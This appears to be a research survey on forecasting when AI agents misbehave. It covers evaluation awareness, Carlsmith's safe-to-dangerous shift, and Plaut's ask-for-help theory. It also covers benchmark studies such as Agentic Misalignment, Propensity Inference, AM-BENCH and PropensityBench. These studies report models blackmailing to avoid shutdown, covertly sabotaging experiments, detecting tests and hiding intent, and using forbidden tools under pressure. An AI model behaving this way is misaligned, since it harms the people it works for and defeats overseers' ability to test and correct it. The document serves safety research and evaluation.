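*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, reports that researchers have seen advanced models detect evaluations and change their behaviour as a result. Even fairly old models contain information that distinguishes tests from real use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, researchers trained simple classifiers to tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of Llama 3.3. The classifiers also worked on real-world prompts, and they labelled existing tests for deception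 as test-like. This shows that the model represents the difference, but not that it acts on it.

Developers report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the testing organisation Apollo Research, cites the card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The model became more likely to mention being tested as training went on, and ended at about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite a different training procedure. Apollo saw a similar rise in its own small training run, even after removing the examples that mentioned testing.

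### Making tests more realistic

The obvious remedy is to make tests look more like real use, by building detailed environments, starting from records of past deployments, or simulating the replies a model gets from its tools. Anthropic tried two improvements to Petri, its automated testing tool: a classifier that checks scenarios for realism, and scenarios its staff had rewritten to be more plausible. Both lowered the rate of evaluation awareness across ten models.

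The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had more success making tests of ordinary work realistic. When it ran real deployment tasks through its testing system, models could not reliably tell the results from the original deployment data, though they could still recognise the safety-relevant scenarios to some extent. As expected under the safe-to-dangerous argument, realism was easier to achieve where less was at stake. The institute found no deliberate research sabotage by three Anthropic models, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

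Records of past deployments may not cover every job that the company plans to give the new model. For example, if the company gives an agent control of its payment software for the first time, it has no records of an agent doing that job.

To rely on the tests that a model fails to recognise, developers would need an accurate measure of its evaluation awareness. They want to check that measure before deployment, but a direct check requires seeing how the model behaves in real deployment. Indirect measures, such as reading the model's reasoning or its internal activity, need the same data to show that they are accurate. One reader of the LessWrong essay considered comparing the model's behaviour in a sham test and a sham deployment. Both would have to be safe, so a smart model could correctly identify both as tests.

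*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, a follow-up to the essay, proposes using trusted people in place of the untrusted model. These people explore copies of the tests and stand-ins for deployment, and try to tell which is which with help from language models. The stand-ins can be realistically dangerous because the explorers are trustworthy. The developers then train a classifier on records of these explorations, since language models can infer a surprising amount from a short text. If neither the people nor the classifier can tell the environments apart, a model of about human-expert ability probably can't either.

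The proposal would take a lot of resources, and its proponents don't expect it to work for AI far beyond human experts. Their main concern is that a model might use its unusual powers of inference to decide where to look, while the classifier has only what people have already found. One commenter added that a model that needs only one opportunity could wait for the most convincing of a billion real situations, and no feasible set of tests would include anything like it. Even a successful bound would rule out only one way for a model to hide its aims.

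### Carlsmith: generalization without room for mistakes

Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk and announced in November 2025 that he would soon join Anthropic, treats the shift as part of a larger problem. In a September 2025 talk, he defined a "dangerous input" as an environment that gives an AI an option with a non-trivial chance of disempowering all of humanity. Safe inputs offer no such option, either because the AI is less capable or because its surroundings restrict it.

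Carlsmith calls the core problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to train and test an AI on safe inputs so that it behaves well on dangerous ones. If a company's agent leaks a database, the company can study the leak and retrain the agent, but developers can't learn from a failure that ends human control. They therefore have to get the move from safe to dangerous inputs right the first time, and again with each later generation of AI.

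Carlsmith doesn't think that this alone makes the problem hopeless. You can be confident that a good friend wouldn't shoot you, even if that friend has never held a gun, and the first crewed moon landing succeeded. What worries him more is the set of difficulties that Carlsmith adds in a longer essay:

- Testers may misjudge behaviour even on safe inputs, especially when an AI takes many complicated actions in a field that they don't understand. They might then reward it for cheating.
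- Developers may recognise bad behaviour without being able to train it away.
- Some safe inputs are unavailable, such as a world in which someone has already cured cancer, and some tasks take too many months to use in training. Safe inputs also become scarcer as AIs become more capable.
- The AI may actively work to mislead its developers, which a nuclear reactor or a virus does not do to the people who study it.
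- Nobody can yet read an AI's internal processes well enough to make up for these gaps.

Carlsmith proposes four steps. Developers first get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, then make sure it isn't faking good behaviour. Next, they study how its behaviour carries over to new inputs until they can justifiably expect it to follow instructions on dangerous ones. Finally, they give it instructions that rule out seizing power. He considers the second step the hardest, because a competent schemer would behave just like an AI with safe motives.

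His hope for the third step rests on an experiment that developers could run if the second step had succeeded. Suppose an AI could do its tasks better by pressing a button that its developers have trained it not to press. They want to know whether it will still refuse when it first meets fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can leave fans of several other teams out of its training and then see how it behaves when it meets them. If it refuses every time, it will probably refuse with Dolphins fans too, provided it isn't trying to mislead anyone.

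A company could check a predictor in the same way. It could fit the predictor to the agent's behaviour on web pages and documentation, then test how well it forecasts the agent's behaviour on payment software in a sealed environment. Accurate forecasts would be good evidence that the predictor works for careless habits and misunderstood instructions, but weak evidence that it works for scheming, because sealed payment software is still a safe input.

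Carlsmith also thinks developers can study AIs far more intensively than anyone can study people. They can test an AI on an enormous range of safe inputs, repeat the tests after every change in its training, and use other AIs to do much of the work. The AI also only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, not on every conceivable input. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

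He is still quite worried, though. Developers could test an AI's behaviour on dangerous inputs directly if they could convince it that a fake chance to seize power was real, but he doubts that this would keep working on an AI smarter than they are. The shift to dangerous inputs may also differ from every shift that developers can test in advance, since real power might change an AI's behaviour in ways that a new set of football fans would not. He therefore advises developers to make an AI more capable while its options are still safe, test it thoroughly, and only then widen its options.

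### Plaut: detect the unfamiliar and act cautiously

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut accepts that AI systems will keep meeting situations unlike those in their training, and that training can't always settle what they should do there. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase in the way. Its training doesn't establish whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Plaut wants the robot to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar and respond cautiously, by asking for help or doing something safe, such as nothing, so that nobody has to predict what it would otherwise have done to the vase.

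The idea has a mathematical basis in the theory of online learning, where an agent has to perform well while still learning. Most results in that field assume the agent can recover from any mistake, so it can try everything and see what works. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) dropped this assumption and gave the agent a mentor who can show it what to do.

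They first proved that if the agent's rate of asking the mentor falls towards zero, then in the worst case the agent becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could always have avoided one. This is because the world may contain so many kinds of situation that the agent never asks about most of them and has to guess.

The agent can do much better under two further assumptions. The first is "local generalization": an action that the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, if *μ(s, a)* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *m(s)* is the mentor's choice there, then for some constant *L*:

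*|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance between s and s′*

The second assumption is that the mentor chooses by a rule from a known set that is simple enough to learn. The set must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations contain enough randomness that no adversary can pick each one exactly. Both dimensions measure the complexity of a set of rules. Under these assumptions, as the agent's working life gets longer, the rate at which it asks the mentor for help and its total extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor both approach zero.

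Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that also have to do useful work, in a world where actions have lasting effects and nobody can reset it. At each moment their agent does the following:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
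3. If nothing is similar enough, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and remembers the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. It also asks at random now and then, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

Their main theorem shows that over *T* steps, both the number of questions and the agent's total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor grow more slowly than *T*. The agent therefore eventually does nearly as well as the mentor on average, while asking less and less often. This may be the first proof that an agent can become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes world without resets.

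The guarantee is weak in practice, because both quantities can grow roughly as *T* to the power *(2n + 1)/(2n + 2)*, where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and other factors, an agent with a million steps would ask about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. Describing a company's programming tasks would probably take many more dimensions. The theorem also requires a mentor who is always available, an agent that observes its situation completely, and perfect measurement of how similar two situations are. The guarantee is only that the agent will match the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may be careless too.

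For cases without a mentor, Plaut and Sarah Liaw proved a related result about agents that can abstain. It assumes that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar, and that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution. An experiment with twelve language models on 144 simulated tasks suggests that models can abstain without becoming much less helpful. When researchers told the models to quit if they couldn't rule out harm, average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The experiment didn't test whether a plain reminder to be careful would have worked as well.

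Plaut intends the method for training well-behaved agents, not for catching misaligned ones, and concedes that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. A company that doesn't trust its agent could instead have a separate program decide when a task is unfamiliar.

### Why unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations would miss some dangerous ones and flag some that are nearly harmless. The agent that makes a company's nightly backups does familiar work, but it could destroy the company's data. An agent can do very little harm when it edits a web page, even in a language it has never used.

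Familiarity indicates safety only if the program measures similarity by features that affect safety. For example, two tasks may use the same tools and almost the same instructions, but one may involve a copy of the customer database and the other the original. A program that compares the text of the tasks would rate them as nearly identical. Local generalization would then fail for that measure of similarity, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

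Real detectors have missed small but important changes of this kind. In one of Plaut's projects, an agent learned a video game in which it had to collect a coin, always placed at the right-hand end of the level. It succeeded about 95 per cent of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and carried on to the right-hand wall. Several sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations, used to decide when the agent should ask for help, did no better than asking at random. Simpler rules, such as asking when the agent had low confidence in its preferred action, did best but were only moderately successful. Plaut suggests that moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than researchers usually study.

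A company could still use unfamiliarity as one input to a predictor, alongside harm potential. If an unfamiliar task involved access to customer data, a human would review it before the agent started. If there was nothing the agent could damage, the task could go ahead and provide new evidence about how the agent behaves. The nightly backup would need strong safeguards because of its permissions alone, no matter how many nights it had run without incident.

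## Experiments: changing features of a situation and measuring misbehaviour

A company that wants to rank its agent's tasks by attempt probability has to know which features of a task make misbehaviour more likely. Researchers can look for these features by building a simulated workplace, changing one thing at a time and counting how often a model misbehaves. Such experiments can show which features affect behaviour in the simulation and whether those effects are regular enough to support a forecast, but they can't settle how a scheming model would act with real power.

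### From demonstrations to controlled comparisons

The best-known experiments in this area were designed to find misbehaviour, not to measure how common it is. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed models from multiple developers in fictional companies, where some took seriously harmful actions that nobody had requested, such as blackmailing an employee to avoid being shut down.

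Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe further cases in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In 11 of 20 runs of one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined an experiment it objected to. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs, and ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs. The researchers warn against using these rates to rank models. They had searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted the details to the models they were working with, so a model with a low rate may not have been tested on a version that would make it fail.

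According to *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticised research of this kind in 2025 for relying on anecdotal evidence and lacking clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. If researchers revise a scenario until a model resists shutdown, the model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the revised text may push it into odd behaviour and could just as well have produced some other behaviour. Running the same scenario with and without the threat of shutdown helps to distinguish these explanations.

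Olli Järviniemi still thinks the demonstrations refute the claim that a developer who uses the best current safety training will get a model that never acts flagrantly against the developer's intentions. But they don't establish why a model acts against those intentions, and a forecast of its behaviour in a new situation depends on the reason.

### Twelve features in eleven simulated workplaces

*Propensity Inference*, which UK AISI researchers published in April 2026, is the most systematic attempt so far to find those reasons. The team measured "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or human intentions. They avoided the word "misaligned" because it implies the model's values differ from ours, and many of the actions they saw had other plausible explanations.

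The experiments used 11 environments built from six scenarios. In one, an AI assistant decides which messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. Suppressing that message counts as unsanctioned behaviour. In another, the model works as a spam filter and receives a security alert about an AI system. In a third, a manager asks an assistant to email a colleague an objection to an imminent purchase of computer chips, and the assistant may fail to send it. Another AI model judged each run against a written description of the behaviour being measured.

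The team then chose 12 features of a situation and built all of them into every environment, with a few exceptions. They called six strategic, because these should matter to a model that pursues goals and protects its ability to pursue them. The other six served as a comparison.

| Feature | What the researchers changed | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| *Strategic* | | |
| Goal instruction | Whether the model has a stated goal | Among the largest effects |
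| Goal conflict | Whether people in the scenario want something different | Among the largest effects |
| Threat to the AI | Whether someone plans to replace or restrict it | Less consistent |
| Oversight | Whether a person will review its actions | Weak and inconsistent |
| Efficacy | Whether the action would achieve anything | Small |
| Privacy of reasoning | Whether people can read its reasoning | Less consistent |
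| *Non-strategic* | | |
| Instruction against misalignment | Whether it is told not to do what people would disapprove of | Among the largest effects |
| Independence instruction | Whether it should act alone or consult people | Among the largest effects |
| Reasoning instruction | How it should think about the task | Fairly consistent |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task | Differs by developer |
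| Date | When the scenario takes place | No consistent pattern |
| Reasoning label | The tag that marks its reasoning | Very small |

For each run, a program drew a value for every feature at random and independently of the others, so that an analyst could separate their effects. If every scenario with a threat also contained a goal conflict, nobody could tell which had changed the model's behaviour. The team collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, and the judge classified 21 per cent of them as unsanctioned. The team had registered its main questions and planned analysis in advance, and it lists where it later departed from the plan.

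### How the regression works

Järviniemi and colleagues analysed the data with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several features affect the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Their equation is:

*P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))*

Here *F₁* to *F₁₂* are the values of the 12 features, and each *c* is the amount by which a feature's value raises or lowers the result. The researchers fitted the baseline, *b*, separately for each model in each environment.

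The equation is easiest to read in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the company's agent misbehaves in 2 per cent of tasks of some kind, so the odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A feature that doubles the odds makes them 2 to 49, a rate of 3.9 per cent. A second feature that also doubles the odds makes them 4 to 49, or 7.5 per cent. Doubling the odds roughly doubles a low rate, but it raises a high rate by a smaller proportion, for example from 50 per cent to 67 per cent.

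The researchers prefer odds to differences in percentage points because a rise from 1 to 5 per cent is a much bigger change in a model's behaviour than a rise from 50 to 54 per cent. The equation assumes that each feature multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other features are.

### What changed the models' behaviour

Strategic and non-strategic features were about equally important. To compare them, the team fitted the regression with only the strategic features, with only the others, with all 12, and with none, then divided the improvement in fit between the two groups. For the 17 models with enough data, strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement on average, and for between 30 and 70 per cent in most models. UK AISI acknowledges in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, that the exact split is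 somewhat arbitrary, because a different choice of features could have changed it.

The clearest strategic effects came from goals. Giving a model a goal, or placing it among people whose aims differed from its own, multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. That would raise the rate for the company's agent from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent. When either feature had a large effect in a particular model and environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92 per cent of the time, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one scenario.

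More capable models seemed to be more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of this trend came from the chip-purchase environment. Recent Claude models often asked the manager to confirm before sending the email, and the judge counted this as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent. A careful human assistant might well have done the same. When the researchers removed this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models, while the effects of most other features barely changed. Across all 12 features, the researchers found no clear trend in how much strategic features mattered as models became more capable.

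Whether the unsanctioned action would succeed had little effect on how often models misbehaved. A model that misbehaves to achieve an outcome should do so less often when the action can't work, for instance when the message it might suppress will reach its reader anyway. The researchers take the small effect as some evidence that models respond more to what stands out in the scenario than to consequences. They caution that the models may not have noticed the action was futile, because the scenarios mentioned this only briefly but spent several paragraphs on goal conflicts.

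This result affects how a company should design a predictor. If an agent calculates consequences, the predictor should look for tasks where the agent would gain from misbehaving. If the agent responds to the story it seems to be in, the predictor should look for conflict and drama in what the agent reads, even where it would gain nothing by misbehaving. Predictors for current models may need to look for some of both, and later models could differ.

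Instructions also had large effects. Models misbehaved less when told to avoid actions that people would disapprove of or when encouraged to consult people. Companies can easily add such instructions, and they are worth having in case an agent is careless or confused about its authority. The experiment doesn't establish that they would restrain an agent with firm aims of its own.

### Circular analysis and how the researchers tried to avoid it

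The team typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of the environments, so they revised the environments until some appeared. This created a risk of circular analysis, which means using the same results both to choose what to study and to draw conclusions.

Suppose researchers write a scenario in which a model is threatened with replacement, and it behaves well. They revise the wording a dozen times until the model misbehaves. Then they remove the threat, and it behaves well again. This is weak evidence that the threat caused the misbehaviour, because the researchers had selected wording that produced misbehaviour in combination with the threat, partly by luck. Almost any other change to that wording would probably lower the rate of misbehaviour too.

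Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision of an environment on randomly chosen models and random combinations of features, not just the combination they expected to produce the most misbehaviour. This made them less likely to tune an environment to one feature or one model.

The protection is incomplete because the random draws favoured conditions that the team expected to produce misbehaviour. Goal conflict, for example, was present in 75 per cent of runs. Revisions could therefore work better for those conditions than for their opposites, which would exaggerate the difference between them. The researchers consider this a minor limitation.

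The researchers are more worried that their environments may not resemble ordinary use, because they kept the scenarios in which something went wrong. Comparisons within an unusual environment can still be fair. Some models also suspected that the scenarios were artificial. Claude Opus 4.5 suspected a test, or at least considered it, about 30 per cent of the time in the transcripts the team checked. The company can't treat the 21 per cent rate of unsanctioned behaviour as a forecast for its own agent, and the team warns that even the relative effects may not carry over to deployment.

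### Explaining old environments and predicting new ones

*Propensity Inference* uses a regression to explain behaviour in the 11 environments where the team collected the data, but it doesn't test whether the regression can predict behaviour in a new one.

That would be hard because the equation needs a baseline *b*, and the researchers estimated each baseline from runs in that environment. A company with a new task has no such runs. The baselines also differ far more than the features can explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku acted in an unsanctioned way in 99 per cent of samples in one environment and in none in four others. Some of the 99 per cent may reflect confusion about the task. Still, knowing that a goal conflict multiplies the odds by 1.5 is of limited use without knowing whether the baseline rate is closer to zero or to 99 per cent.

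The 12 features also miss much of what affects behaviour within an environment, although general features like these are the ones a predictor could carry over to a new task. For a few pairs of models and environments, the team ran the same configurations 30 times to estimate how well any formula based on the configurations' features could do. A larger regression that included details specific to each environment captured about half of the explainable variation on average, while the standard regression often captured much less. Some of these details, such as how theatrical a security alert sounded, had large effects, but small changes of phrasing had almost none.

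A company that already knows roughly how often its agent oversteps in one kind of task could still use the regression's odds ratios to help decide which versions of that task deserve more review. The odds ratios would be much less reliable for comparing different kinds of task, such as web pages and payment software.

Järviniemi has proposed a more demanding standard, which is to judge work on propensities by how accurately it predicts behaviour in environments left out of the analysis. Researchers could fit a predictor to ten environments, test it on an eleventh, and repeat until each of the eleven has been left out once. The predictor could be a regression, a language model that picks out relevant features, a language model trained to give probabilities directly, or a method that examines the tested model's internal activity. Scoring them all the same way would show which approach predicts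 best and give researchers a measure to improve on.

This would also help with a problem the team describes. Building environments in which all 12 features made sense was slow, and the small number of truly different environments limits the strength of the evidence. Language models could write and simulate many more environments, and could identify features that nobody had deliberately varied. These simulations would take less work but would probably be less carefully controlled.

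*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) used held-out tests to predict how often a model would succeed at tasks it had never attempted. The researchers based each prediction on the probabilities that the model assigned to the steps in 500 recorded agent runs, and on the results of the other 99 models in the study. In the environment that supplied the recordings, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. In two other environments it was between 0.65 and 0.78. This is encouraging, but the study forecast success for an unfamiliar model, whereas the company knows its agent and wants to forecast misbehaviour in an unfamiliar situation.

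*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) comes closer in one respect. The researchers inferred a model's beliefs from its answers to questions about probability, and used them to predict its decisions. They also fitted the method to two subjects and tested it on a third. The method worked much worse for less capable models, which suggests that behaviour may become easier to predict as models grow more coherent. However, the decisions were answers to prompts, and none involved a temptation to misbehave.

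### Different models respond to different features

*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that one set of odds ratios probably wouldn't work for every model, which makes a predictor much harder to build. It adapts the "fraud triangle", a criminological theory that people commit fraud when they face pressure, have an opportunity, and can justify the act to themselves. In the adapted version, an agent doing routine office work discovers a threat to itself or its goals, along with an opportunity to respond harmfully.

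The benchmark has 35 scenarios, one for each combination of five threats and seven industries. Unlike many earlier scenarios, they have no urgent deadlines, and the agent has to discover the threat and the opportunity by reading emails and documents. The researchers collected 25 responses per scenario from each of ten models. Average rates of misaligned action ranged from 0.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no two models had the same pattern of weaknesses.

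They then removed the threat, the opportunity, or both. I calculated the last column below from their rates, and it would be the same in every row if all models responded alike.

| Model | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Both | Effect of the threat on the odds when the opportunity is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 7.0% | × 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 62.1% | × 3.1 |
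| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 33.1% | × 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 12.5% | × 1.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 36.3% | × 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 14.3% | × 0.8 |

A threat roughly triples the odds of misbehaviour for Gemini 3.1 Pro but slightly lowers them for GPT-5.4 mini. A company that applied an effect estimated on one model to another could get even its direction wrong.

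The same figures cast doubt on the assumption that features multiply the odds independently. For GPT-5.4, a threat alone raised the rate from 0.3 to 2.3 per cent, and an opportunity alone raised it to 8.9 per cent. If the two effects on the odds multiplied, the rate with both would be roughly 43 per cent, but it was 12.5 per cent. The 43 per cent estimate is rough because the 0.3 per cent rate amounts to only a few responses. Averaging over unlike scenarios can also produce a similar discrepancy. Järviniemi and colleagues found no significant interactions between features, but their check was brief and centred on whether the action would succeed. A predictor that ignored interactions could badly overestimate the danger of tasks with several warning signs.

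Some results in *AM-BENCH* are more useful for prediction than others. When the researchers removed both the threat and the opportunity, no model misbehaved in more than 1.3 per cent of responses, so these two features separate the risky scenarios from the rest. The benchmark shows less clearly which kind of threat is worst. It has only one scenario per threat in each industry, and the opportunities also differ, so a high rate could come from another detail of the scenario.

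The models' stated reasoning would have been a poor guide on its own. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6 per cent of responses, but it recognised the threat, the opportunity and the impropriety and explained its choice in only 30 per cent. It must therefore have taken some harmful actions without fully explaining what it was doing, and a company that waited for its agent to write down a plan would miss them.

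Predictions can also go out of date when a developer releases a new model. The average rate of misbehaviour fell from 7.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.2 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, and from 12.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 4.2 per cent for GPT-5.5. In these cases, relying on the old forecast would only lead to some unnecessary review, but the rate could rise with the next model.

### Pressure and wording

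Pressure is another feature a company could look for before a task begins, since it often knows about deadlines and shortages in advance. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of pressure in 979 scenarios covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and the spread of AI systems beyond human control. In each scenario, the model has a safe tool and a harmful one, both simulated, and is told that either would complete the task. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do.

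The safe tool always fails, with an error message that attributes the failure to the underlying system. The model can then keep trying, give up, or use the harmful tool. If it doesn't use the harmful tool, it receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure from increasingly senior people. The researchers varied six kinds of pressure, including lack of time, financial loss, threats to the model, and assurances that nobody is watching.

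Scale AI, the data company that helped build the benchmark, reports that models chose the harmful tool in 18.6 per cent of scenarios on average without pressure and 46.9 per cent with it, almost a fourfold increase in the odds. OpenAI's o3 had one of the lowest rates without pressure, at about 2 per cent. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent.

Some of this increase may have causes other than the pressure. A model fails a scenario if it uses the harmful tool at any point, and a model under pressure has up to 13 rounds to do so instead of one. The safe tool also fails repeatedly in these runs. To isolate the effect of pressure, researchers would need to compare them with equally long runs that contained only neutral messages. Whatever the cause of the increase, the figures suggest that a company should pay attention when an agent keeps failing at a task that its managers insist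 on.

Wording had a surprisingly large effect. When the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent, an almost eightfold increase in the odds, although the tool did the same thing and came with the same warnings. A description of the task's permissions and possible damage would have been identical in both versions. Predicting attempt probability may therefore require the text that the agent sees, including details that a safety engineer would consider trivial.

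### What models say and what agents do

When asked about the harmful tools, the models in *PropensityBench* classified them as unsafe more than 99 per cent of the time on average, but many of the models still used them under pressure. This mismatch between answers and actions matters because the easiest way to predict an agent's behaviour would be to describe a situation to the underlying model and ask what it would do.

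Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a language model's answers to questionnaires are a poor guide to how an agent will behave. An agent combines a model with software that supplies information, memory and tools. Inferring the agent's behaviour from the model's answers requires assuming that this software makes no important difference, an assumption they call "scaffold-generalization".

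They give four reasons to doubt it. A questionnaire describes a situation in a few sentences and draws attention to the moral issue, but an agent might have to notice one important email among others about lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. The questionnaire usually offers a short list of answers, while an agent can combine many small actions that each look harmless. An agent also sees the results of its actions and adapts to them. Finally, its software may prompt it to plan and remember in ways a single question does not.

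The most direct evidence they cite comes from comparing chat models with agents built on them. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents, and Kumar and colleagues reported similar results for agents that use a web browser. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a misaligned model, it behaved well in conversational tests but not in agentic tasks.

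Other evidence is less direct. Models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning, and larger models do this too. If a model gives opposite answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer is a wrong forecast. Supporting software can also greatly improve a model's performance. In one case, it raised the share of a model's solutions to a set of machine-learning problems that beat the median human from 13.6 to 59.1 per cent. But this shows a change in skill, and an agent can become more skilful without becoming more willing to do harm.

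Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and regard the question as open. A cleaner test would give the same model each situation twice, once as a description and once as a working environment, and measure how often its answers matched its actions. If they matched well for some kinds of task, a company could rely on questions for those tasks, since questions take less work than simulations, and run simulations only for the rest.

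Their criticism applies to a predictor that relies on the agent's account of itself, but less to one that learns from records of what agents did, even if that predictor is a language model reading a description of the task. Such a predictor would still miss information if it received only a summary, because whoever wrote the summary would already have decided what was important.

To check whether a test measures what it should, they also suggest training models to have a known dangerous tendency and seeing whether the test detects it across varied situations and software. The company could similarly check its predictor by training a copy of its agent to misbehave in certain kinds of task and seeing whether the predictor flags those tasks. This still wouldn't test the predictor against a model that hides its tendencies.

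### When a better score doesn't mean better behaviour

Training can weaken the link between a test and the behaviour it is supposed to represent. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report encountering this problem at Anthropic after Claude 4 models blackmailed people in the *Agentic Misalignment* scenarios. To stop this behaviour, they first trained a model on tens of thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI could act badly but doesn't.

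In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 originally misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases on average. Training on examples of good conduct lowered this only to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1 per cent. But this training didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

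Training on a different set of examples generalised better. In these, the model gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, but was not tempted itself and had no tools. These examples produced the same improvement on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much training data, and the resulting model did best overall on an older version of the audit. The researchers think that learning the reasons for good behaviour helps a model in unfamiliar situations more than copying the behaviour does. They say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and their experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

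The same pattern appeared in Anthropic's released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas resembling the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

A predictor fitted to the original tests would have wrongly learned that threats and goal conflicts no longer led to misbehaviour, when the training had mainly changed how the model responded to familiar types of scenario. The company could make the same mistake if it retrained its agent on every task that its predictor flagged. The agent would improve on those tasks, and the predictor would appear to show that the danger had passed. To check, the company would need a varied set of test situations that it never used for training.

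## Statistical forecasts: estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

In most of these experiments, misbehaviour was common enough to measure. An agent's most serious failures in ordinary work may be far rarer. In the worked example, the company's agent attempted harm in ten tasks out of a million. If the company had tested the agent on 1,000 of those tasks, picked at random, it would have had a 99 per cent chance of seeing no attempts.

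### What clean tests can rule out

If an agent misbehaves in a share *p* of tasks, the chance that it misbehaves in none of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. So *n* tests without misbehaviour rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate above about 3/*n*.

A thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. To rule out rates above one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 clean tests. To rule out rates above one in ten million, it would need about 30 million. At £1 per simulated task, those 30 million tests would cost £30 million, and the company would have to pay again for each new model.

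Rates this low still matter because people use the models so much. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will turn up regularly after release. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling takes too much computation to be practical.

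Counting failures also discards information. A test the agent nearly failed counts the same as one where failure was never likely, although the near miss is much better evidence of future failures.

### Elicitation probability

Researchers can measure near misses because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce different responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most likely response, but it complied at least once with 74 per cent of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each.

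*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces a given behaviour. If the query is one of the company's tasks and the behaviour is an attempt to do harm, this is the attempt probability.

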